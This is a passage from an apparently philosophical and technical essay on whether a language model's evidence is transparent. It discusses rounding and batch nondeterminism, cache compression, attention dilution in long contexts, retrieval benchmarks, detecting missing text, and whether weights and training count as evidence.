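This mixes two candidates for evidence. If the evidence is the text, {1} does entail that the evidence is {1}. If the evidence is what the state leaves open, {1, 2} entails that the evidence is {1, 2}. Access seems to fail only if we take the evidence from the text and ask whether the state entails it. Sensitivity does fail, because the network's credences cannot differ between contexts 1 and 2.

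### Adding the noise to the situation

In the noisy ring, context 2 can produce state 2 or state 3, so if a situation specifies only the context, no function maps each situation to a state. We could instead define the evidence in a context as the set of contexts that can share a state with it. The evidence is then {1, 2, 3} in context 2 and {2, 3, 4} in context 3, so positive access fails, just as it does for the unmarked clock.

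But suppose a situation also specifies which state the encoder produced. There are now eight equally likely situations, such as (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), where the first number is the context and the second is the state. The proposition "my state is 2" is the set {(1, 2), (2, 2)}. Propositions of this form are disjoint and cover all eight situations, so they form a partition again.

The new description does not recover any lost information about the context. State 2 still leaves contexts 1 and 2 equally likely, though it implies that the encoder slipped to the next state if the context was 1 and did not slip if the context was 2. So whether the evidence forms a partition depends on how finely we describe the situations.

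### Rounding and quantization

Computers store each activation in a limited number of bits. Two common formats, fp16 and bf16, both use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes and is less precise. Rounding a number to bf16 once can change it by up to 0.4%. These errors build up only modestly. In a case study of Gemma-4 models, *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) found that activations computed in bf16 typically differed by 0.3% to 1.3% from those computed in fp32, a 32-bit format.

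Rounding is deterministic and draws sharp boundaries. If we round to whole numbers, 1.4 and 1.6 end up in different cells, while 1.6 and 2.4 share one, even though the second pair is further apart. The clock observer's eyesight has no such boundaries, because she may confuse any position with its neighbours.

Rounding can merge prompts that exact arithmetic would keep distinct. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the final vectors for a sequence and for a copy with its last token repeated once become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, if information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, with strings of repeated digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

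Barbero and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5, a model since superseded, a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last element. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 elements. This error is weaker evidence of merging because a hint to check carefully helped considerably, and because they measured activations only in Gemma.

How many contexts must rounding merge? *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives an upper limit on how many inputs a transformer can distinguish. If the input is m vectors of d numbers each, the numbers lie between −r and r, and the precision is ε, the limit is

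(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm).

A vector of length at most r in d dimensions can take at most (1 + 2r/ε)^d values that are all at least ε apart. With d = 4,096 and r/ε = 100, this bound is about 10^9,434 for a single token, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. The final vector is more limiting because its size stays the same however long the prompt is. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits each. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible final vectors, so some of those prompts must share a final vector. Almost all of them are gibberish, and they can still be distinguished by the activations at earlier positions.

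Quantization rounds more coarsely to save memory and time. When von Strauss rounded stored activations from an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to four bits, 1,713 pairs of sampled prompts collided, while rounding to eight bits produced no collisions. The test was deliberately crude, using one scale for each layer, set by the largest activation, so a few extreme values made the steps coarse for the rest. It also rounded the activations after the model had finished running, so it does not show how a model running with four-bit activations would behave.

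Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network instead of coarsening the original network's outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 2.28 apart with four-bit weights, up from 1.27 before rounding. Their algorithm still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from the four-bit model's activations.

Rounding can also cause errors without merging anything. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines a hand-built transformer that looks up a position i by matching it against the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, the best match for position 7 is position 7. In bf16, the first number rounds to 0.699 for both 6 and 7, while the second rounds to 0.116 for 6 and 0.100 for 7. The vectors still differ, but position 6 now gets the higher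 score, so the network reads the symbol there every time. Its output still partitions the contexts, but by the symbol at position 6 instead of the one at position 7, as its designer intended.

### When other people's requests change the arithmetic

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that such rounding differences can change which token a model chooses when the top probabilities are close.

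Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the same request can therefore give different results depending on which other requests are in the batch. Because this loss depends on other inputs, it looks like noise to anyone who considers only the user's text, but the text and the batch together may completely determine the result.

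*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B by changing the batch size between 4, 8 and 16. The models always picked the most probable token, so the effect did not come from random sampling.

| Number format | Different first token | Different token at position 20 |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 2.1% of texts | 25% |
| fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| fp32 | None | None |

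In bf16, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by about 1%. In Gemma, it moved them slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did.

Lossy encoding probably seldom makes two ordinary prompts share a full set of activations. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their algorithm still recovers a prompt if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest gap between the vectors for different next tokens. In von Strauss's figures for a small GPT-2 model, the nearest other prompt was at least about 20% of a typical vector's length away for 99% of the sampled prompts, which suggests how much noise might be tolerable. But these were different models, and two prompts that differ by a single word could be much closer.

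Overlap is easier to produce in a single output. Suppose context A leads to "yes" in one batch and "no" in another, while B always leads to "yes" and C always to "no". Then "yes" is compatible with A and B, and "no" is compatible with A and C. This matters mainly when the two highest-scoring tokens have close scores. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that switching TinyLlama between bf16 and fp16 never changed the first token in 100 prompts. The switch moved each token's score by about 0.026, while the average gap between the two highest scores was 0.70.

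Khatri also trained probes to classify texts from their activations. When both runs had processed the same prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed, but 12.9% changed once the runs had generated different tokens. A small numerical difference can therefore lead the model to generate different text, which then becomes part of its context.

Engineers can remove much of this dependence without redescribing anything, by using programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *DiFR* (2025), such programs give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same.

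### Compressed and discarded caches

To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, a language model's software caches the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions. In long conversations, this cache can fill most of the available memory. Engineers can shrink it by storing its numbers in fewer bits or by deleting the vectors for some positions.

Storing fewer bits per number is ordinary quantization, which is deterministic and can leave far more bits than are needed to identify each token. Llama-3.1-8B caches 65,536 numbers per token, or about a million bits in a 16-bit format. At four bits per number, over 260,000 bits remain, and 17 would be enough to identify the token. The cache therefore has the capacity to keep tokens distinct, but a particular compression method may still fail to do so.

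Deleting positions is deterministic if a fixed rule picks them, such as dropping the oldest or those that have received the least attention. It is noisy if the software picks at random, and it depends on other inputs if the software deletes more when the server is busy. In each case, the remaining vectors may still identify the deleted text, but the model may be unable to use them to make up for the loss, as with the blocked coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*.

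The timing of deletion also matters, because a rule that deletes positions before the user asks a question has to rely on a guess about what the question will be. The state then separates contexts by what seemed important before the question, and the answer can depend only on those differences.

### States of fixed size

An attention cache grows with the text, while a recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token. The new state depends only on the old state and the new token.

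A toy version of such a layer shows the effect of limited precision. Let the state s start at 0, and let each coin toss x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) change it to (s + x)/2. After heads, tails, heads, the state in binary is 0.101. In exact arithmetic, the digits list every toss, latest first, so the encoding loses nothing if the sequence's length is known. If the computer keeps only eight binary places, the state records only the last eight tosses. After 64 tosses of a fair coin, it preserves 8 of 64 bits, and the possible sequences fall into 256 disjoint cells.

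This loss is deterministic and permanent. Once two histories produce the same state, adding the same text to both will always leave their states identical. A model with attention could go back to an earlier token, but a purely recurrent one can't. The state's size also limits how many texts it can distinguish. With a vocabulary the size of Llama's, a state of a million 16-bit numbers could not give every possible text of more than about 940,000 tokens its own value, even if it used every bit perfectly. Trained layers probably merge much shorter texts.

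Hybrid models such as Qwen3.8-27B combine recurrent layers with attention. Two contexts are in the same cell only if they agree in both the recurrent state and the attention cache, so the combined partition is at least as fine as the partition given by either one alone. Batch-dependent rounding can add noise to both the state and the cache.

### Summaries of earlier conversation

When a conversation gets too long, some systems replace the original messages with a summary written by the model. The information loss is often noisy, because the software samples the summary's tokens at random.

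Suppose there are four equally likely conversations. The user mentions an allergy and an injury in the first, an injury and night shifts in the second, night shifts and a dog in the third, and a dog and an allergy in the fourth. If the summary keeps one of the two facts at random, "the user has an injury" could come from the first conversation or the second. As in the noisy ring, the summary preserves 1 bit and the sets of possible conversations overlap. Always keeping the fact that comes first alphabetically would merge the first and fourth conversations and preserve 1.5 bits, with no overlap.

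Always choosing the most probable token would not reliably make a summary deterministic. A quarter of Khatri's bf16 runs had diverged by the twentieth token, and most summaries are longer than that.

Deleting the original conversation also changes how the model's own summary of it counts as evidence. While the conversation is still in the context window, an ideal agent learns nothing new about the world from the summary. After the deletion, the agent can no longer check the summary against the original, so it should allow for possible omissions and errors.

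A summary can discard nearly all the detail in a record and still keep everything relevant to a given question. For example, 64 coin tosses have 2^64 possible records but only 65 possible numbers of heads, and an ideal observer needs only the number of heads to estimate the coin's bias. If a model gives the count a different weight from the full record, the inconsistency comes from how the model uses the evidence, not from the lossy encoding.

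### Is it too easy to restore a partition?

One could object that adding the noise to the description of the situation proves nothing, because it always works. We could do the same for the unmarked clock by including the exact state of the observer's brain, or for a faulty thermometer by including its reading. If this were enough for transparency, every physical system would have it.

The objection is right about the formal result, but updating depends on which propositions the system's beliefs track, and a new description does not change that. In the noisy ring, conditionalizing on "my state is 2" gives credence 1/2 to each of contexts 1 and 2, as does conditionalizing on {1, 2}. The state can be just a device for calculating credences, like the guess in Isaacs and Russell's models, and the system need not have credences about it.

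One way to test whether a system can take its own state into account is to tell it later that its encoder slipped. If it can, it should become certain of context 1 after state 2, and of context 2 after state 3. If it has credences only about the contexts, the news will not help it. The finer description is justified for the first system because its beliefs respond to "my state is 2" and it can combine that proposition with new evidence. For the second system, the partition exists only in the observer's model.

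Where the noise enters also matters. Schwarz points out that an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor may also be imperfectly sensitive to the sensor's state, in which case nothing may play the traditional role of evidence. The same could happen in a network if we took an early layer's activations as its state and batch-dependent rounding disturbed the later layers. "My early activations are s" would still partition the situations, but the network's credences would not follow that partition perfectly. We could account for the difference by including the batch in the description. An engineer with the server's logs could use the resulting partition, but nothing suggests that language models have credences about which other users' requests shared their batch.

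## What do attention limits and retrieval failures do to transparency?

A passage can have no effect on a network's answer even when the network's activations, after rounding and compression, still identify every word of it. In long contexts, one likely cause is that attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so each token's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer.

### How attention spreads out

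Each layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side. A head computes a score for every token it can attend to, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, token i gets the weight

exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)].

The head then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than every other token, and the others all have the same score. In a text of n tokens, its attention weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ is about 148. With the same 5-point lead, it gets about 60% of the weight among 100 tokens but only about 0.15% among 100,000. A contribution that small may be lost in rounding to bf16. To keep 60% of the weight among 100,000 tokens, the token would need a lead of about 11.9.

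Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that every softmax head eventually spreads its attention this way. If all the scores for n tokens lie between m and M, no token's weight can exceed e^(M − m)/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. In a network with a fixed vocabulary, the scores stay within such limits however long the text is.

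The theorem does not imply that attention fails at the lengths used in practice. In two Gemma models given about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and 5.8, close to the lead in the example. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow a head to put up to 96% of its weight on one token among 100,000. Some heads could therefore still put most of their weight on one token in texts too long for most heads to do so.

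Engineers can also change how a head assigns its weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the score lead a token needs under softmax grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It studies an alternative that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, which keeps the required lead constant. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that applying softmax to only a fixed number of top-scoring tokens also stops the weight from spreading out.

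Ordinary softmax gives every token some weight, so in exact arithmetic even a diluted passage usually changes the output slightly. A sparse attention head can give a token zero weight, and its output then doesn't depend on what that token's own vector contains. The head therefore produces exactly the same output for some different contexts. But it follows a fixed rule, and grouping contexts by their output still partitions them.

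### Dilution in a trained model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small model they had trained to search its own context. The context holds documents, each with a four-digit code, and the model has to output the code of the document that best answers a query. They trained it with 256 documents in the context and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

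| Documents in context | Right document's share of layer 19's attention output | At least one head in layer 19 ranks it first | Model outputs its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The attention output shrank by only about 36% over this range. Later layers therefore still received a vector of roughly the usual size, but it blended irrelevant documents. Some heads kept scoring the right document highest even when the model failed to name it, so someone who knew which head to trust could have done better than the model.

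Gollapudi and colleagues also restricted the model's later layers to attend only to the 256 documents that had scored highest in layer 16. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model of the same size. The documents were the same, so much of the original failure came from how the model distributed its attention. The accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, a much stronger model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. The researchers did not measure attention inside Gemini, so that decline could have a different cause.

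### Long-context tests from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early result was that models' accuracy depended on where the relevant information appeared in their input. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document containing the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or the end and lowest when it was in the middle, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). Every model tested did better at some positions than at others, both on this task and when looking up a value in a long list of key–value pairs.

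Later models became very good at finding a single odd sentence in a long text, the "needle in a haystack" test. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) objected that models could pass such tests by matching words in the question to words in the needle, so they wrote questions that share almost no words with the needle. For example, the needle is that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

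Small models still do poorly on this test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Adjusting how the network encodes positions based on the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. So the unmodified model often failed to use text that the same weights could use when positions were encoded differently.

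The content of the surrounding text matters as well as its length. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the relevant passage in the context and added either random passages or passages that a search had found related to the question. The related passages lowered task scores more, and the difference grew as more passages were added. Dilution would produce this effect if related passages get higher attention scores than random ones. A token whose attention score leads 99 others by 2 instead of 5 would get 7% of the weight instead of 60%. But attention to the right place may not be enough, since *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls with length even when models retrieve the evidence perfectly.

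The strongest models of 2026 have nearly solved the simpler kinds of retrieval. Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Tracing connections through a long text remains harder. In the GraphWalks test, a model gets a list of links between points and has to follow them. Its answers receive an F1 score, which falls when they omit correct items or include wrong ones. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens for finding the points that link directly to a given point. For searching outwards step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

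Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, found much sharper failures in models from earlier in the year. They filled about 128,000 tokens with "words" made of random letters and asked models to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time when it could write up to 128,000 tokens. When the words were shorter, so that the same number of tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000, it succeeded 10% of the time. The amount a model has to check can therefore matter more than the length of its context.

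### Is unused text unused evidence?

Suppose a long context contains the sentence "The museum closes on 4 May", and a model gives the same credences it would have given if the sentence had said 9 May. If the model's evidence is the text in its context, its credences fail to reflect some of its evidence. If its evidence is whatever its credences respond to, the date was not part of its evidence.

Under either description, the model's credences fail to be sensitive to the text. This doesn't imply a failure of transparency, for the same reason as with an encoder that merges two contexts.

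A low score doesn't show that a passage had no effect. The model may have raised its credence in the right answer without making that answer the most probable one. It may also have run out of room to answer, which Jain and Velingker identify as the main cause of failure in their tests. To show that a passage has no effect, an experimenter would have to change what it says, keep everything else fixed, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. She would also have to do this with different questions, because a date that has no effect on one answer may affect another.

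High scores can mislead too, since a model may guess the answer from what it learned in training. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the NoLiMa test to reduce this problem. The adapted test requires the model to cite the lines that support its answer, and some contexts contain a line that contradicts common knowledge. An answer that follows that line can hardly have come from training alone. The citation is weaker evidence, because a model could produce an answer first and then find a line to support it.

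Dilution usually weakens a passage's influence gradually, so we have to decide how small an effect still counts. If contexts match only when they produce identical credences, they form a partition, but hardly any text is then wholly unused. If we instead ignore differences of up to 0.05, a context that produces credence 0.54 matches one that produces 0.50 and one that produces 0.58, but those two do not match each other. The sets of matching contexts then overlap, as they do for the unmarked clock, and transparency fails.

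This failure could easily be an artefact of the tolerance we chose. We could attribute it to the model only if an experiment showed that the model itself confuses neighbouring cases. For example, its later answers might vary so much between runs that they could not reliably reflect the difference between 0.50 and 0.54. If the model instead acts whenever its credence exceeds a fixed threshold, its actions sort the contexts into two non-overlapping groups.

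### The same passage in a different place

Position effects can look like a clearer kind of irrationality, since where a notice appears in a context usually has no bearing on whether it is true. Suppose a notice gives the museum's closing month as either May or June, and it appears either at the start of the context or in the middle. The model responds correctly to a notice at the start, but a notice in the middle has the same effect on it whichever month it gives. Its credences then sort the four situations into three cells:

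- the notice is at the start and says May;
- the notice is at the start and says June;
- the notice is in the middle and says either.

These cells form a partition, so evidence defined by them is transparent. They also pass Isaacs and Russell's test, because the model's credences depend only on which cell it is in. The coarser division into "says May" and "says June" fails both halves of the test, because in the middle the model's credences do not vary with the month, and for a given month they vary with the position.

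On the context view, the model responds differently to equally good evidence for no good reason. On the evidence-role view, the position determines whether the model gets the evidence at all. Similarly, lighting can determine whether a person is able to read a notice on a wall, and no one would call her irrational because her beliefs depend on it.

The model would make a different mistake if it treated the notice's position as evidence about the month, favouring May whenever the notice was in the middle, whatever the notice said. If both months were equally likely and the position was unrelated to them, its credence in May should be 1/2 in that case. A credence of 0.8 would be a failure to conditionalize properly on the cell, but not a failure of transparency.

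Average accuracy cannot separate these cases. If half the notices placed in the middle say May, a model that always answers "May" is right half the time, and so is a model that guesses. An experiment would have to record the credences for every combination of message and position, with enough trials of each. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests nine models on 50 problems per condition. With independent samples of that size and accuracies near 50%, a difference of almost 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

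Jain and Velingker found the most striking effect of arrangement. They added eight decoys to the list of random words. Each decoy was a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. In one version they scattered the decoys through the list, and in another they grouped them near the correct run. All three models used a high reasoning setting and could write up to 16,000 tokens.

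| Model | No decoys | Scattered decoys | Decoys grouped near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The decoys were of the same kind in both versions, so the models could recognize the correct run and reject the false ones when the runs were close together. Jain and Velingker suggest that a group of nearly sorted runs forms a distinctive region that models can find quickly. If so, the arrangement affected how much the models had to search within their output limit, and a larger limit would move some contexts into different cells. With the same weights and text, the model's credences would respond to more of the text.

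### Noticing that something is missing

In the tests so far, the relevant text was in the context. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the average context had only 5,000 tokens. The best of the 14 models, Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 score of 71.2. No model scored above 40.0 on the code. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

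For comparison, Fu and colleagues also inserted lines from Harry Potter and asked three models to find them. On the poems, all three scored about 99.5, but they scored only 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding missing lines. This probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find than additions, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original poem.

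In another test, which bears more directly on the cause, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". This raised the three models' average scores from 66.9 to 83.3, from 40.2 to 62.1 and from 35.5 to 52.1. They suggest that attention has trouble with gaps because a gap contains no token to attend to. But the marker also shows the model where lines are missing, so the improvement does not prove this explanation.

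Softmax makes it hard for an attention head to represent that nothing matched. The weights add up to 1 even when no token matches the head's query, so the head outputs an average of irrelevant content. Some models add an "attention sink", an extra term in the softmax denominator that can absorb weight without contributing to the output. If a sink scores 5 points higher than each of 100 irrelevant tokens, it takes 60% of the weight, and later layers could use the weak output as a sign that nothing matched. With 100,000 irrelevant tokens, the same sink takes only 0.15%. In the document search that Gollapudi and colleagues tested, a sink raised accuracy with 10,000 documents only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

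A newer test of absence is to ask a model for *all* the runs of words that meet a condition when only one does. The correct answer is the same as if it were asked for any one such run, but the model has to establish that there are no others. Jain and Velingker found that this change of wording reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 93% to 59% on its high reasoning setting and from 91% to 20% on its low one. GPT-5.4's fell from 95% to 93%. Opus 4.6's rose from 87% to 99%, but only because it had refused to answer some of the original questions.

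*AbsenceBench* includes both the complete document and the shortened copy in the context, which together entail which lines are missing. A model that overlooks a missing line has failed to work out something its context entails, which is not yet a failure of negative access.

### Treating absent text as present

A closer parallel to the red wall is a model that answers as if it had read a passage that is not there. In the good case, a search tool adds a page that gives the museum's closing date. In the bad case, the page gives no date, but the model reports one and attributes it to the page. An externalist could say that the model's evidence is {good} in the good case and {good, bad} in the bad case. On that view, the model in the bad case lacks the evidence that the page gives a date, but its evidence does not entail that this evidence is missing, so negative access fails.

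The model's behaviour alone does not require this description. If the model has the same credences in both cases, the evidence-role view assigns it {good, bad} in both, and the model is overconfident. If its credence that the page gives a date is reliably 0.99 in the good case and 0.90 in the bad one, the view assigns it {good} in the good case and {bad} in the bad one, and the model makes too little use of a difference to which it already responds. Its evidence is transparent either way.

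Negative access fails only if the good case provides evidence that the bad case does not, even though the model cannot use the difference. The view that evidence is knowledge could support the claim that the good case provides this extra evidence. The model might know in the good case that the page gives a date, but it cannot know this in the bad case, because the page gives none. This argument requires the model to be reliable, since a model that often invents dates probably does not know that the page gives one even when the page does. A high rate of false reports therefore makes a failure of the red-wall type harder to establish.

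An experiment would need matched contexts with and without the passage, and three measurements:

- how often the model correctly says that the passage is present;
- how often it says so when the passage is absent;
- its credence that the passage is present, which the experimenter should ask about separately from the museum.

The last measurement matters because a model can give a date from training while recognizing that the page does not contain one. The error rates have to be kept separate because a combined score such as F1 hides the difference between them. Suppose ten lines are missing from a poem. A model that lists all ten plus nine that are not missing has an F1 score of 0.69, while a model that lists only five of the missing lines has a score of 0.67. Only the second model overlooked missing lines, and this does not show that it believed they were present.

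The rates also determine how much confidence to place in a "found" report that may be false. But even exact rates would not establish the philosophical premise that evidence is knowledge, though they can show that a model is reliable in the good case and mistaken in the bad one.

### "Not found" and "does not exist"

Many systems keep their documents outside the context and give the model a search tool. An empty result can mean that no suitable document exists, that the search missed one, or that the search never ran properly. If the tool returns "No results" in all three cases, the model can't tell them apart by reasoning about that string. The model's evidence is weak, but it can still be transparent.

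The three cups case has a similar structure when the agent may fail to peek. If she doesn't look, she learns nothing about the ball, so her evidence about it is entailed by what she would have learned by looking under cup 1 and seeing no ball. Gallow points out that the Brouwer principle fails whenever one possible body of total evidence entails another in this way. A search tool can restore the partition by returning different messages for "search completed, no matches" and "search failed".

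The difference between a search that finds nothing and a search that fails should affect the model's credences. Suppose the model starts with 50% credence that a document exists, and a completed search finds existing documents 80% of the time. If a completed search returns no matches, its credence should fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the search fails for an unrelated reason and the tool reports an error, its credence should stay at 50%. If searches fail 10% of the time and the tool returns "No results" for those too, an empty result should lower its credence to about 22%.

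To test whether a model can make the distinction, an experimenter could keep the empty result fixed and vary the description of the tool. If a completed search finds only 30% of existing documents, the model's credence that the document exists should be 41% after an empty result, compared with 17% for the better tool. A model that gives the same answer for both tools treats "not found" as a fact about the documents instead of the result of a fallible search. That would be an error in updating, since the model's context contains everything it needs to distinguish them.

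When a model searches its own context, it receives no separate signal of whether the search worked. The model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained has to output a code even if no document answers the query, and in their tests one always does, so its accuracy cannot show whether it could distinguish a document it has missed from one that is not there. A suitable test would remove the right document from half of the contexts, allow the answer "none", and record the model's credence that no document answers the query. If that credence is the same whether the document is missing or overlooked, the model's evidence about the document is the same in both situations and rules out neither.

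## Are the weights, or the training behind them, evidence?

A language model can often answer a question when neither its context window nor a search tool contains the answer. For example, it can name Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space. The information comes from its weights, and it got there through training on texts that mention her.

We could describe the weights as a *prior*. Conditionalization needs starting credences as well as evidence, and the weights determine how the model will respond to any context. We could also describe them as *stored evidence*, like a person's memory of reading about Tereshkova. Or the evidence might be the training text, which the model no longer has, and the weights might be only the *result* of that evidence, like the beliefs of someone who has forgotten how she acquired them.

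An ideal Bayesian should believe the same thing whether we count her training as evidence or as the source of her prior. Suppose she starts out thinking every bias of a coin equally likely. In training she sees eight tosses, six of them heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 7/10. Her context then contains two more tosses, both tails, and the probability falls to 7/12. It is 7/12 whether we treat the 7/10 as her prior and the two tails as her evidence, or treat all ten tosses as her evidence. The two descriptions can give different answers when an agent loses information or updates badly, and neural networks do both.

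### Which situations should we compare?

The weights can serve as the state in the same-state construction. Suppose the situations are all the conversations that one deployed model might have. The weights are the same in all of them, so they rule out none of them. The resulting partition has a single cell, which makes the evidence transparent but useless, since it can't even distinguish a context that mentions a museum from one that doesn't.

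By Halpern and Moses's definition, the model would still know every fact that holds in all these conversations, including facts that no training text mentioned.

The weights are useful as evidence only if we let the training vary across possible situations. In some of these situations, another woman flew first, the newspapers reported it, and training on those reports produced different weights. The actual weights rule out many such situations. Training also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the texts, but if each situation specifies those choices, it determines the weights. Grouping training histories by the weights they produce then gives a partition, and the model's credences respond to at least some of the differences between the groups.

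Whether the weights are a prior or evidence depends partly on the question. If we want to explain why a model gave two users different answers, we should hold the weights fixed and treat them as a prior. But to explain why it names Tereshkova at all, we have to compare it with models that were trained differently.

### How much of its training can a model retain?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 GB. Morris and colleagues put the tokens at about 7 TB, which is less than 4 bits per token and so makes sense only as a compressed size. Uncompressed, at 17 bits per token, they would take up about 32 TB.

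The 16 GB of weights amount to 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so they have at most 2 to the power of 1.28 × 10¹¹ possible settings. If 7 TB is the compressed size of the training data, there are roughly 2 to the power of 5.6 × 10¹³ comparably plausible training sets. Since there are far more training sets than settings, many different histories must lead to the same weights, and no model of this size can be perfectly sensitive to its history.

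This argument depends on finite precision, since a single real number with infinitely many digits could record an entire library. It is compatible with transparency, because the merged histories still form a partition.

Models retain even less information about their training data than the size of their weights allows. Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random token sequences. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Models memorized more as the training set grew, until they levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

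The figure depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for random labels. The table applies each figure to a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total | Share of 7 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
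| Size of the weights | 16 | 16 GB | 0.23% |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 0.05% |
| Artificial facts | 2 | 2 GB | 0.03% |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.8 GB | 0.01% |

The last three rows are extrapolations from other models, and Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because training may not find the best weights. But even the hard limit in the first row is under a quarter of one percent.

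When a model's training set of real text exceeds its capacity, the model memorizes less about individual sequences and learns more patterns that hold across them. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's prediction error on a sequence whether the sequence had been in its training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the F1 score was 0.96 with 19 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Their fitted formula predicts a score of 0.5 for any model with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

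They also gave models the beginning of a sequence and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. With enough training data, models completed unseen sequences about as often as sequences from training. A model's ability to reproduce a text therefore doesn't show that it has stored that text.

These are averages, and a passage that appears in thousands of documents may leave a clear trace. Even removing one ordinary document would probably change some weights slightly, because small differences spread through the later steps of training. But those changes might not affect what the model believes about the document's subject.

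### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

A model can retain facts from its training texts without retaining the texts themselves. If the weights store these facts as evidence, we would expect the model to use them for any question to which they are relevant.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and then asked the models to name the person who fitted a description. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description before the name. When the sentences had put the name first, it never gave the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. Models did not have this problem when the statement was in their context.

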